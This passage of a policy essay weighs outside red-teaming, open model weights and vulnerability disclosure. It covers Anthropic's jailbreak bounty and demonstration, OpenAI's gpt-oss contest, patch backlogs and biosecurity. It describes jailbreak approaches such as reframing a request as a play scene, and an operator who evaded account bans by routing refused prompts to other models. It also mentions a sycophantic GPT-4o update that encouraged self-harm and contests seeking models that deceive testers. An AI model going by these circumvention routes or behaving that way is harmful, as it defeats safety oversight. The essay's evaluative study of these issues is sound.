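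### Code that anyone may read

Publishing code lets outsiders look for flaws but, unlike a bounty, does not pay them to. OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first, gives an idea of how quickly people find flaws in public code under favourable conditions. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter traced 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 back to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the code at the start of that period, even though the developers had recently audited it at length. Half of the 87 went unreported for more than two and a half years.

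Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models on the data, and only one fitted acceptably. In that model, the rate of discovery eventually falls in inverse proportion to time, as in Anderson's K/t. Under that model, people had found about two thirds of the original flaws by the end, and the pace had dropped from one every 20 days to one every 42. If the curve continued, the next halving would take about 14 years. But nobody recorded how hard people were looking, so part of the decline could be due to waning interest.

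Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* and found the same trend. They also examined 1,630 flaws in Firefox, which has a much larger community of developers. Firefox's flaws had shorter lifetimes on average, and Shi and colleagues suggest the larger community, trial releases and bug tracker as possible reasons. But Firefox had nearly ten times as many known flaws for its size. The larger community may have found flaws sooner, but it had not made Firefox safer than OpenBSD.

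Sometimes almost nobody checks code that is open to everyone. Much of the web encrypts its traffic with OpenSSL, a free code library. In April 2014, a flaw in it called Heartbleed was made public. It let attackers obtain passwords and private keys remotely, and between 24 and 55 percent of popular encrypted sites were exposed. Anyone could have read the faulty lines, but The Register (2014) estimated that perhaps two people had studied them, the programmer who wrote them and the colleague who accepted them.

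OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. It had one full-time developer according to CACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, but none according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020). Almost 1,500 reported problems were waiting for an answer. Steve Marquess, a founder of the foundation behind OpenSSL, told CACM that the key word in Raymond's slogan, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", was "enough".

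After Heartbleed, a new Linux Foundation fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code, and donations paid for two more developers. People had reported 66 flaws in the roughly sixteen years before Heartbleed and reported 110 in the five years after it, although the code was equally public throughout. OpenSSL only began recording vulnerabilities in 2002, but even counting from then, the yearly rate rose about fourfold. Walden concludes that a short list of known flaws may only mean that nobody has looked hard for them.

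### Anthropic's invited bounty and its public demonstration

Walden's warning also applies when a company announces that testers failed to break its AI model. The best-documented case involves Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the invitation-only bounty in which Anthropic first tested its classifiers. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, chosen for their experience, available time and ethical judgement, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to find a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the bounty ran for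 two months with a prize of up to $15,000, and that nobody succeeded. It puts the effort at more than 3,000 hours. The paper estimates 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The interval is wide because Anthropic had to work out the hours from a survey of participants.

Anthropic then opened an eight-level public demonstration, which The Decoder reported would run from February 3 to 10, 2025. According to a later summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, including jailbreak attempts. The system held for five days, but four people eventually passed all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one participant had found a true universal jailbreak.

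*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a redesigned version that needs much less compute. The test had eight questions, and a language model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as one from a model with no safeguards. In more than 1,700 hours of trying, no attack got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to that model's.

| Exercise | Effort | Task | Universal jailbreaks |
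|---|---|---|---|
| Invited bounty | about 183 people, two months, roughly 4,720 hours | ten questions | 0 |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 people, about a week, over 300,000 interactions | eight levels | 1 |
| Test of the 2026 version | over 1,700 hours | eight questions | 0 |

The numbers are far too small to show that the public was better at finding universal jailbreaks than the invited testers. If every participant in both exercises had the same 1-in-339 chance of finding one, a group of 183 would still have had a 58 percent chance of finding none. The results would also be unsurprising if the public were somewhat better or somewhat worse.

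The exercises also had different prizes, lengths and targets. Anthropic calls the system in the bounty a prototype, so the public may have attacked a different version. The 2026 result is even harder to compare with the others because the defence, the questions and the amount of effort had all changed. A clean result after 1,700 hours could be due to a better filter, but it could also be because testers spent little more than a third of the hours they had spent on the original.

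The figures are more useful for judging how much to trust a clean result. If none of 183 people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.6 percent, or about one person in 60, at 95 percent confidence. If the rate were 1 in 339, a thousand people of the same ability would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak. This arithmetic treats people as equally skilled and independent, which they are not, but it shows why a popular model, which will face more than 183 attackers, needs more than a few hundred testers.

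In August 2025, OpenAI invited the public to find new flaws in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights it had just released. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) describes the contest, which ran on the data-science site Kaggle and offered $500,000 in prizes. OpenAI wanted testers to look for subtle failures, such as a model that deceives its users, games its instructions or behaves differently when it detects a test. It argued that such flaws call for "thousands of independent minds attacking from novel angles". This applies Raymond's slogan to AI, and it is a reasonable approach given the bounty evidence. But the contest began after the models' release, so any lessons would mainly benefit later models.

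### What a closed team does better

A developer's own staff have some advantages that even a large group of outside testers lacks, such as access to a version of the model without safeguards. Grading the results in *Constitutional Classifiers++* required such a version, because a vague answer can mean either that the filter worked or that the model never knew the answer. Someone who attacks only the guarded product can't easily tell which.

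Some questions are also too dangerous to hand to strangers. For the invited bounty, Anthropic deliberately used ten questions whose answers would not be hazardous, as stand-ins for the ones it feared. A small team of vetted specialists can ask the real questions and judge whether an answer would work. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to bring in chemists or virologists for this purpose. Where governments classify the relevant knowledge, as with nuclear weapons, people who can recognise a correct answer may be forbidden to discuss it with outsiders.

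Anthropic also ran 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts against its model, and according to the later summary the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. No bounty could measure a change like that as cheaply or repeat the measurement after every adjustment. But generated attacks tend to be variations on what somebody has already thought of. The 4.4 percent figure measures how well the classifiers handle those variations, and doesn't show how likely a determined person is to succeed.

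Staff can also start looking for flaws before the product ships. Atefi and colleagues found signs that flaws are easier to find in development versions of the browsers, and in Firefox more than half of the staff's reports concerned those versions. Few ordinary people run them, so staff can remove the easy flaws before most users are exposed. Staff also found most of the flaws in both browsers, 52 percent in Chromium and 70 percent in Firefox, so the record of bug bounties is not a reason to replace staff with outside testers.

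### Who chooses the questions

When a company tests its own model, it also decides what counts as failure. When Anthropic announced its results, the programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that only a single jailbreak for all ten questions counted, since one that worked on some of them would still have exposed worrying gaps. The strict standard makes sense if the danger is a novice who needs help at every stage of building a weapon, but less sense if it is a trained chemist who is missing one step. Anthropic had to choose which kind of attacker to test for, and "no universal jailbreak" is reassuring mainly to people who agree with its choice.

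In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) start from ordinary software, where the number of routes through a program grows too fast for anyone to test them all. Any claim about a whole program is therefore a prediction from a sample, and it has to assume how the untested errors are distributed, because nobody knows. They argue that the same is true of language models, and that companies use announcements and routines that look like guarantees to make up the difference between what testing can establish and what the public wants to hear. They find too little diversity and outside participation in those routines.

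Neither a small team nor a crowd can test everything, so incomplete testing isn't in itself a reason to bring in outsiders. The stronger argument is about who chooses the tests. People with similar training, working for a company that wants to release its product, are likely to choose tests that are skewed in ways none of them will notice, and more hours from the same people won't correct the skew.

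Inviting the public may not correct it either. In the gpt-oss contest, the testers came from outside, but OpenAI still wrote the brief. Weedon pointed out that the brief gave little emphasis to harms people already worried about, such as sexual material involving children, misinformation and unhealthy attachments to chatbots. OpenAI asked for new flaws without making clear which ones it already knew about or what it had done about them. She wanted the company to publish how it ranked the findings and whether they changed anything. Without that, a contest can produce many reports without changing the developer's view of the risks.

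Professional habits also narrow what testers look for. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about red-teaming AI and 69 about red-teaming conventional computer systems. None of the conventional teams reported exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI teams reported scanning the system for weaknesses or exploiting the ordinary software around the model. A real attacker would use whichever part was weakest. Published papers may not reflect what company teams do in private, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that each profession has been testing only its own part of the product.

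### Widening the testing without releasing the weights

The argument from many testers assumes that arrangements narrower than publication would not bring most of the same benefit. Much of the evidence for outside testing counts against this premise. Researchers found bugs in Twitter without its source code, and a member of the public found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's demonstration without the model's weights. In terms of the condition on *m*, an arrangement that brings in testers but gives attackers no new access raises *m* and leaves *a* and λ roughly unchanged, so it can do more good than publication even if it attracts fewer people.

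Outsiders can test a system only if its developer allows it, and many developers don't. According to Hall and colleagues, even some bug bounties have terms that forbid participants to examine the system. Security researchers faced decades of legal threats before companies learned to tell them apart from criminals, and Hall and colleagues think AI researchers are now near the start of the same process.

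The usual remedy is a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). It would protect researchers from lawsuits and from having their accounts closed. Losing an account is the more immediate worry for someone who studies a hosted model, because they need the account to use the model.

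Developers slow attackers down by banning accounts that behave suspiciously, but these bans can also catch outside researchers, because probing a filter looks suspicious. If anyone could avoid a ban by claiming to do research, attackers would claim it too, and λ would fall. Registering researchers in advance would deal with this, but if the developer kept the register, it would again be choosing its own critics. A university or other independent body could vet researchers instead. It would sometimes make mistakes, but an impostor on the register would have only an account that the developer could monitor, which gives much less access than a copy of the weights.

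Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws and a centre to pass them on to every developer affected. Software has similar arrangements, but the need may be greater in AI because models from different companies often share weaknesses, so telling only one company about an attack can leave others exposed. Spelda and Stritecky cite research in which automatically generated attacks worked against a range of models.

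Sinha and colleagues disagree with those who want a separate centre for AI flaws. They would rather extend the existing channels for software flaws, since an attack on an AI product may pass through both the model and the code around it. Their argument is the stronger one for products such as AI agents, which combine a model with a lot of ordinary software. It's less clear that a centre used to handling buffer overflows would know what to do with a report that a model gives sound advice on growing a pathogen. Either arrangement would be better than relying on a company to respond to an email, though the company may still be unable to fix the flaws it learns about.

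A safe harbour still leaves outsiders testing the product with its safeguards on. Embedding outside evaluators in the company could give them the same access as staff, including to the model without safeguards and to unreleased versions. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged to do the same at OpenAI. At the start of October the pledge was less than a month old, too recent to show what such evaluators would find.

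The value of bringing in outside evaluators will depend on the terms. Letting them choose their own questions, see the list of known flaws and publish without the company's approval would answer most of the objections to in-house testing. If the company sets the questions and approves the report, they are closer to extra staff. Even on the best terms, they can ask questions the company would prefer not to ask, but there will be too few of them to supply the variety that made large bounties productive, so a developer would need bounties and safe harbours as well.

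Some research remains impossible under all these arrangements unless the developer gives more access. An outsider who can only send requests sees what a model does but not why, and critics argue that this "black-box" access makes flaws harder to analyse and repair. A researcher needs the weights, or something close to them, to study a model's inner workings or see how it behaves after retraining. A developer could offer much of this access on its own machines to researchers it approves. Publishing the weights would most help the researchers whom no developer would invite, who are also the hardest to tell apart from attackers.

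## Whether a flaw that is found can be fixed

Extra testers make a system safer only if someone repairs what they find and the repair reaches the people at risk. Supporters of open models often assume both will happen. Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation told a conference in Lisbon that everyone can see the flaws in an open model, which also allows people to fix them, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* People can often fix the flaws they see in ordinary software, though repairs take longer than the slogan about many eyes suggests. Developers of AI models can usually only make a failure rarer. In biology, a flaw in a model may expose people to a disease for which no vaccine exists.

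### From a report to an installed patch

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw in ordinary software first reports it privately to the maintainer. The maintainer reproduces the problem, writes a fix, checks that it breaks nothing else and releases it as a patch, which users then have to install. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that, by convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after the patch, whichever comes first.

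The deadline pressures maintainers who would otherwise do nothing. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) cites research by Arora and colleagues, which found that when finders published flaws immediately, vendors produced patches sooner and were more likely to produce one at all, but attacks also increased.

Publishing a flaw helps attackers because many users are still unprotected at that point. Before publication, only the finder, the maintainer and perhaps a few attackers know about the flaw, but afterwards every attacker can learn of it on the same day. Withholding the details for 45 days helps only partly, since an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what the maintainer changed. A company with closed code can try to hide a repair inside a routine update, but an open-source project makes its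 repairs in public.

Many users take more than 45 days to install a patch. In Verizon's annual study of data breaches, the median time organisations took to fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, according to Information Security Buzz (2026). The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Organisations fully fixed 26 percent of those in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren't Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reported that Verizon blamed "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time". Attackers got in through software flaws in 31 percent of breaches, more often than through stolen passwords for the first time. Verizon's researchers thought this was due more to the growing backlog of patches than to attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*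 (2026).

Some attackers exploit a flaw before its patch is released. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* cites Google estimates that attackers began exploiting a flaw 63 days after its patch on average in 2018, but about seven days before it by 2025. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't mean that they find most flaws first. But when attackers do find a flaw first, keeping it secret until the patch is ready mainly keeps the victims uninformed. An early warning would at least let victims switch off the affected feature.

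### The flaws that AI found in 2026

Anthropic has used its Claude models, including Mythos Preview, to search widely used open-source software for flaws. It did this alongside Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected defenders early access. Anthropic publishes a running count of what happens to its reports. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the May count, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November count.

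| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The patched share was low in May partly because many reports were only weeks old. By November, every report in the May count was more than five months old, but even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, about three fifths of them would still have been open.

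That estimate is rough. Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. It also removed many duplicate reports from its totals before the November update (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), and some of those may have been May reports. The count covers flaws of every severity, and maintainers may reasonably leave minor ones for later. But the share patched was not much higher for serious flaws in May, when maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 that Anthropic rated high or critical.

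Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, according to Anthropic. This figure presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, so it indicates how long a repair takes once someone gets to it. Most of the delay comes from having too few people to handle the reports. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly. They were also getting large numbers of poor AI-generated reports from elsewhere.

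Anthropic also has a backlog. By November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real, including some duplicates. Only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 without the firms' review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them.

Companies that fix their own code have been much faster. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had helped business customers patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic is reporting on its own products, but it plausibly explains the speed by noting that these companies were repairing code they controlled, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure. If so, funding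 maintainers would shorten open-source delays.

In the worked example from Anderson's model, outsiders did 19 hours of testing for every hour by staff, and only testing that led to repairs counted. If 12 percent of the outsiders' work led to repairs, *m* would be about 3.3 instead of 20. The open system would then suffer a successful attack about every 820 hours, compared with every 5,000 hours for a closed system whose secrecy works. Under shared access, the open system would still go more than three times as long between successful attacks as the closed one. The share of outside work that leads to repairs will rise as maintainers catch up, but a developer who expects a worldwide community to improve its product needs to plan for the repairs as well as the testing.

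### Rescorla's doubt

Slow patching raises the possibility that looking for flaws does more harm than good. The security engineer Eric Rescorla made this case in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she reports it, the maintainer publishes a patch, attackers learn about the flaw, and users who haven't installed the patch suffer losses P. If she keeps quiet, nothing happens unless someone else finds it. Rescorla assumed that any later finder would be an attacker, who would exploit the flaw secretly and cause losses S before it became public and caused P as well. If *r* is the probability of rediscovery, reporting reduces the expected losses only when

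r(S + P) > P.

If P is 100 and S is 20, reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery is above 83 percent.

If researchers were using up the supply of flaws, they should have found fewer as a program got older. Rescorla tested this by tracing 1,391 flaws in a public database back to the versions that introduced them. In the best case for flaw-finding, half the flaws in a program would be gone after about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no decline. If the supply is practically endless, an attacker is unlikely to come across the same flaw as the researcher.

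Rescorla also considered the case where every flaw is eventually found by somebody. Keeping quiet would then only postpone the losses, but most people prefer a later loss to an earlier one. If future losses count for 3 percent less each year, a discovery by an attacker would have to do about 12 percent more damage than one by an honest finder to justify reporting. He doubted that the difference was even 10 percent, since heavy secret use of a flaw soon attracts attention. He warned that his data were poor and limited the argument to routine flaws of familiar kinds.

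Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did, and Rescorla agreed that the question needed more study. The following year, Ozment examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited a finder for 182 flaws, and at least 14 of these (7.7 percent) had two or more independent finders before the patch came out. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) reported a rediscovery rate of 12.7 percent among more than 2,600 flaws, ranging from 10.8 percent for Chrome to 21.9 percent for Android.

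These rates are too high to ignore, but they don't prove Rescorla wrong. If *r* is 7.7 percent, his condition holds only if secret exploitation does twelve times as much damage as the public attacks. At 12.7 percent, it would have to do about seven times as much. The real chance of rediscovery must be higher than Ozment measured, because he could count only people who reported a flaw to Microsoft during the months it was working on a patch, whereas an attacker may have years. Nobody in this exchange had good measurements of S and P.

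In a message that Rescorla quoted, Ariel Waissbein, another member of the mailing list, argued that the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and finds general solutions. One report can then lead programmers to remove a whole class of errors, including ones nobody has reported. Rescorla's paper allows for this, since it exempts research into new kinds of flaw and into automatic ways of finding them.

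AI affects both sides of Rescorla's inequality. If many people run similar models over the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which increases *r*. The security firm VulnCheck found several cases in Anthropic's records where a patch appeared to predate Anthropic's report. In one case, the firm AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic reported it. But AI also helps attackers exploit a flaw once it is public, which increases *P*. Rescorla wrote that faster patching would make disclosure more attractive and faster attacks would make it less so. His assumption that rediscovery is rare looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2004, but his worry about slow patching looks better founded.

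### Why developers suppress failures in a model

A programmer who receives a good report of a flaw in ordinary software can usually find the faulty lines and change them. A language model's behaviour comes instead from billions of weights acting together, and developers can't yet reliably identify which ones caused it to answer a forbidden question.

Suppose a tester discovers that a model will answer a dangerous request if it is written as a scene in a play. The developer can write hundreds of similar scenes, pair each with a refusal and train the model on them. The model will then refuse most requests of this kind, but the knowledge behind the answer remains in its weights, and a request written as a museum catalogue may still bring it out. Too much of this training also makes the model refuse harmless requests from playwrights.

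A filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs can do better, because it can block a subject however the user frames the request. It also avoids the hardest version of Anderson's problem, in which a system has a huge number of rare flaws and each repair removes only one. Anthropic's classifiers are filters of this kind, and they greatly reduced the success of generated jailbreaks. But a filter does not change the model, and it works only where the developer runs the model.

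Fixing the cause would mean removing the dangerous knowledge from the model. Developers can leave some material out of the training data or try to erase what a model has learned from it. Either way, they risk removing knowledge that doctors and chemists need, and a capable model may be able to work out part of what is missing. In Anthropic's reply to the July letter, Amodei called research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" a possible way to make open-weight models safer. If such methods work, developers will have to apply them before release.

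A developer also has trouble telling whether a repair has worked. With ordinary software, an engineer can often repeat the attack, read the changed code and see why the attack now fails. With a model, the failure of the original prompt is little evidence that the thousands of ways to rephrase it will also fail, so testers have to sample again. Hall and colleagues write that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the particular attack somebody found. By that standard, a developer who has blocked the reported prompts may not have fixed the vulnerability.

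Some failures in AI products are ordinary software faults. If an agent can send a company's files to a stranger because someone gave it too many permissions, an engineer can remove the extra ones. That fix works no matter how an attacker words the request. Outside testing is most useful where reports lead to changes like this one.

### When one failure affects several developers

Models from different companies share weaknesses partly because their developers train on much of the same public text and teach refusals by similar methods. Distillation can pass weaknesses from one model to another, and one set of open weights may have thousands of modified versions.

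Coordinated disclosure works best when one maintainer can make a lasting repair. When several companies' models share a flaw, the finder has to decide whom to tell. Telling only one company leaves the others exposed, but telling twenty makes a leak more likely, and the first to announce a fix alerts attackers to a weakness in the other nineteen. Software already has this problem. Ozment cites a game-theoretic model by Cavusoglu and colleagues in which no disclosure policy can guarantee that every vendor will issue a patch when a flaw affects several of them. With AI, some of the affected models will be open-weight, and nobody can patch the copies.

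It is also harder to say when the secrecy should end. Software users need to know about a flaw so that they install the patch, and once they have, the details are mostly harmless. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so they need the details less. The details also stay dangerous for longer, because an attacker can vary a published jailbreak to find versions that the developer's training missed. A developer may be able to block a prompt within ninety days, but related prompts may still work.

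Keeping a flaw secret forever would be a poor answer, because customers need to know how reliable a safeguard is and other developers need to learn from the failure. Whoever finds the flaw could publish the type of weakness, how often the attack worked and how the developer responded, but withhold the working prompts. This would give attackers a hint, but help them much less than a ready-made attack would.

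In its software programme, Anthropic publishes a hash of the full report on each flaw, a technique that could make such partial disclosure easier to trust. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can check that the two match. A researcher who finds a jailbreak could publish a hash of her report on the day she submits it. If the developer later denied that she had known about the problem by then, she could show the report to an independent reviewer without publishing it. The hash wouldn't prove that the developer had received the report, so she would also need the developer's acknowledgement.

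### When the fix is a vaccine

The worst failure a tester could report is that a model gives real help with making a biological weapon. The developer of a hosted model can block the answer, but people would still be vulnerable to the weapon, and finding the failure doesn't help anyone develop a vaccine. This is the main reason biology is the hardest case for the argument that having many testers makes AI safer.

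Anthropic's reply to the July letter argues that defence could take much longer than attack. Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models may be able to turn viruses of pandemic potential into weapons quickly, using widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The first vaccines were authorised in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, so "multi-year" is fair only if it includes manufacture and distribution. It should include them, because a vaccine protects nobody until it reaches people, and a year after those first authorisations many people in poorer countries were still waiting for a dose.

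| | Ordinary software | Hosted AI model | New pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a fix | About two weeks once a maintainer gets to a serious flaw, but many wait for months | Days for a filter, longer for retraining | Nearly a year for the first Covid-19 vaccines, which was unusually fast |
| Delivering it | A median of 43 days in organisations | Almost at once, on the developer's servers | Many months to several years |
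| What the fix achieves | Usually closes the hole | Blocks the reported attack and some of its relatives | Reduces illness and death, often without stopping infection |

One reply to Amodei is that defenders can stop an attack before a vaccine is needed. Many companies that make DNA to order check the customer and the requested sequence, and refuse orders that look dangerous. Like a filter on a hosted model, this screening works at a few central points, and suppliers can update it much faster than anyone can vaccinate a population. But it covers only the suppliers that take part, and it detects known threats more reliably than new ones. It also helps less if Amodei is right that widely available materials could be enough for an attack.

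Sceptics also point out that information is only part of what an attacker needs. Laboratory work depends on practised skill, and experiments fail for reasons that written instructions don't mention. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attack in the 1990s failed. This is good evidence that such attacks have been hard, and it should lower estimates of how likely they are. It's weaker evidence that they would be hard for an attacker who can ask an expert model what went wrong after every failure, and it doesn't show how long the defence would take if an attack succeeded.

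The best answer to the problem of timing is to build defences that don't depend on which pathogen is spreading. Good masks, ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light can reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet. Governments can stockpile masks and improve buildings in advance, so these measures can start working long before anyone designs a vaccine. But these defences are far from ready. Refitting schools, hospitals and public transport would take years, and people would still infect one another at home.

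These replies weaken Amodei's claim that biology will strongly favour the attacker, but they give little support to the claim that publishing a model lets a community fix its dangers. That is because screening, laboratory skill and clean air all protect people whether or not outsiders have the weights. Amodei presents the asymmetry as a worry that testing could confirm or dispel, which is about as much as this evidence supports.

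### Why Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to differ from software

The comparison with software was already common in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full weights of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped replicate GPT-2 as a master's student, drew on the same field, like other critics of OpenAI. He pointed out that people who find software flaws often delay publication by only about a month. That delay makes sense if a patch will be ready by then, but no similar fix was expected for the public's willingness to believe fake text.

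Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the factors that decide whether publication helps. Those on the attackers' side are whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication is most useful to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what a developer publishes. A new idea mainly helps experts, while model weights especially help people who couldn't afford to train the model.

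Defenders also benefit from publication only if they didn't already have the knowledge and can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to deliver. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, but fixing a weakness in door locks requires work at every building. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and he knew of no completely effective remedy except giving up master keys. Publishing nuclear research helps defenders even less, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

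Software does well on most of these factors. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to do worse because it imitates people, so its misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, exploiting people's trust in familiar voices. That trust is useful and very hard to change. Software that detects synthetic speech might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it widely could mean monitoring everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They left out the other benefits of publication, which could still outweigh the harm.

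Six years later, Shevlane and Dafoe's factors have held up better than their contrast between fields. They wrote that software patches are often easy to make within weeks, but thousands of flaws found by AI have since overwhelmed the people who write the patches. Finding software flaws is one of the most worrying abilities of the 2026 models, but software is also the kind of system that Shevlane and Dafoe considered easiest to repair. A model that is good at finding these flaws may therefore help defenders more than their general conclusion suggests, provided that maintainers can keep up. Their argument fits biology much better, and they gave the example of viruses for which vaccines are very hard to make.

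They also rejected a common defence of publication, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every developer can excuse its own release by pointing to the others. This rule is sensible for setting norms, but it conflicts with judging a release by its marginal risk, which may be small if an equivalent is already free to download.

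## What cannot be undone once model weights are public

A developer can repair a hosted model because everyone uses the same copy. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later in 2025. People download it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. If somebody found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could publish a better version but could not make anyone switch.

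### What a developer gives up

After publication, a developer can no longer withdraw the model, update the copies in use, see what people ask of it or cut off someone who misuses it. People running their own copies can also leave out the filters, which are separate programs. A licence is a weak substitute for these powers. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

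Some control over public weights remains in practice. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people rent access from a hosting company, which can run filters and close accounts. Hugging Face can also remove a model from its site. Casper and colleagues accept that such steps can make a model much harder to get. But nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have, and the people most determined to misuse a model are the most likely to have kept one.

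Some users want this permanence. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as one benefit of open weights that a provider can't change or retire a model people depend on. A hospital that has spent a year checking a model for its own use has good reason to want it to stay the same. But AISI also warns that for models with dangerous capabilities, the same permanence creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

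The owner of a stolen cryptographic key can replace it cheaply, but a developer cannot do the same with stolen model weights. Training a replacement model takes a leading developer months and a great deal of money, and the stolen copy still works as well as before. In this respect, weights are more like a secret message than a key, because nobody can make a person who has read the message forget it.

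A stolen password for a hosted AI service is easier to deal with than public model weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's credentials for an AI service and used them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That was a serious failure, but cancelling the credentials ends this kind of access.

### The accounts Anthropic banned

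The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments.

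The platform's operator was back within days and changed the software so that prompts Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. Some users kept reaching Claude through partners whose contracts prevented Anthropic from retaining their conversations, so even a hosted model has traffic its developer can't fully monitor.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest, which Anthropic believes gave mostly clerical help. Other filters did not stop Claude Opus 5 from drafting a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and did little to hinder two projects on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed the filter to stop novices from making known weapons, but these were trained scientists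 studying new compounds that might also become medicines.

Hosting therefore allowed Anthropic to discover the work, warn others and keep one researcher away from its best models, but it did not keep determined people out. If they had downloaded a model instead, its developer would probably never have known about them.

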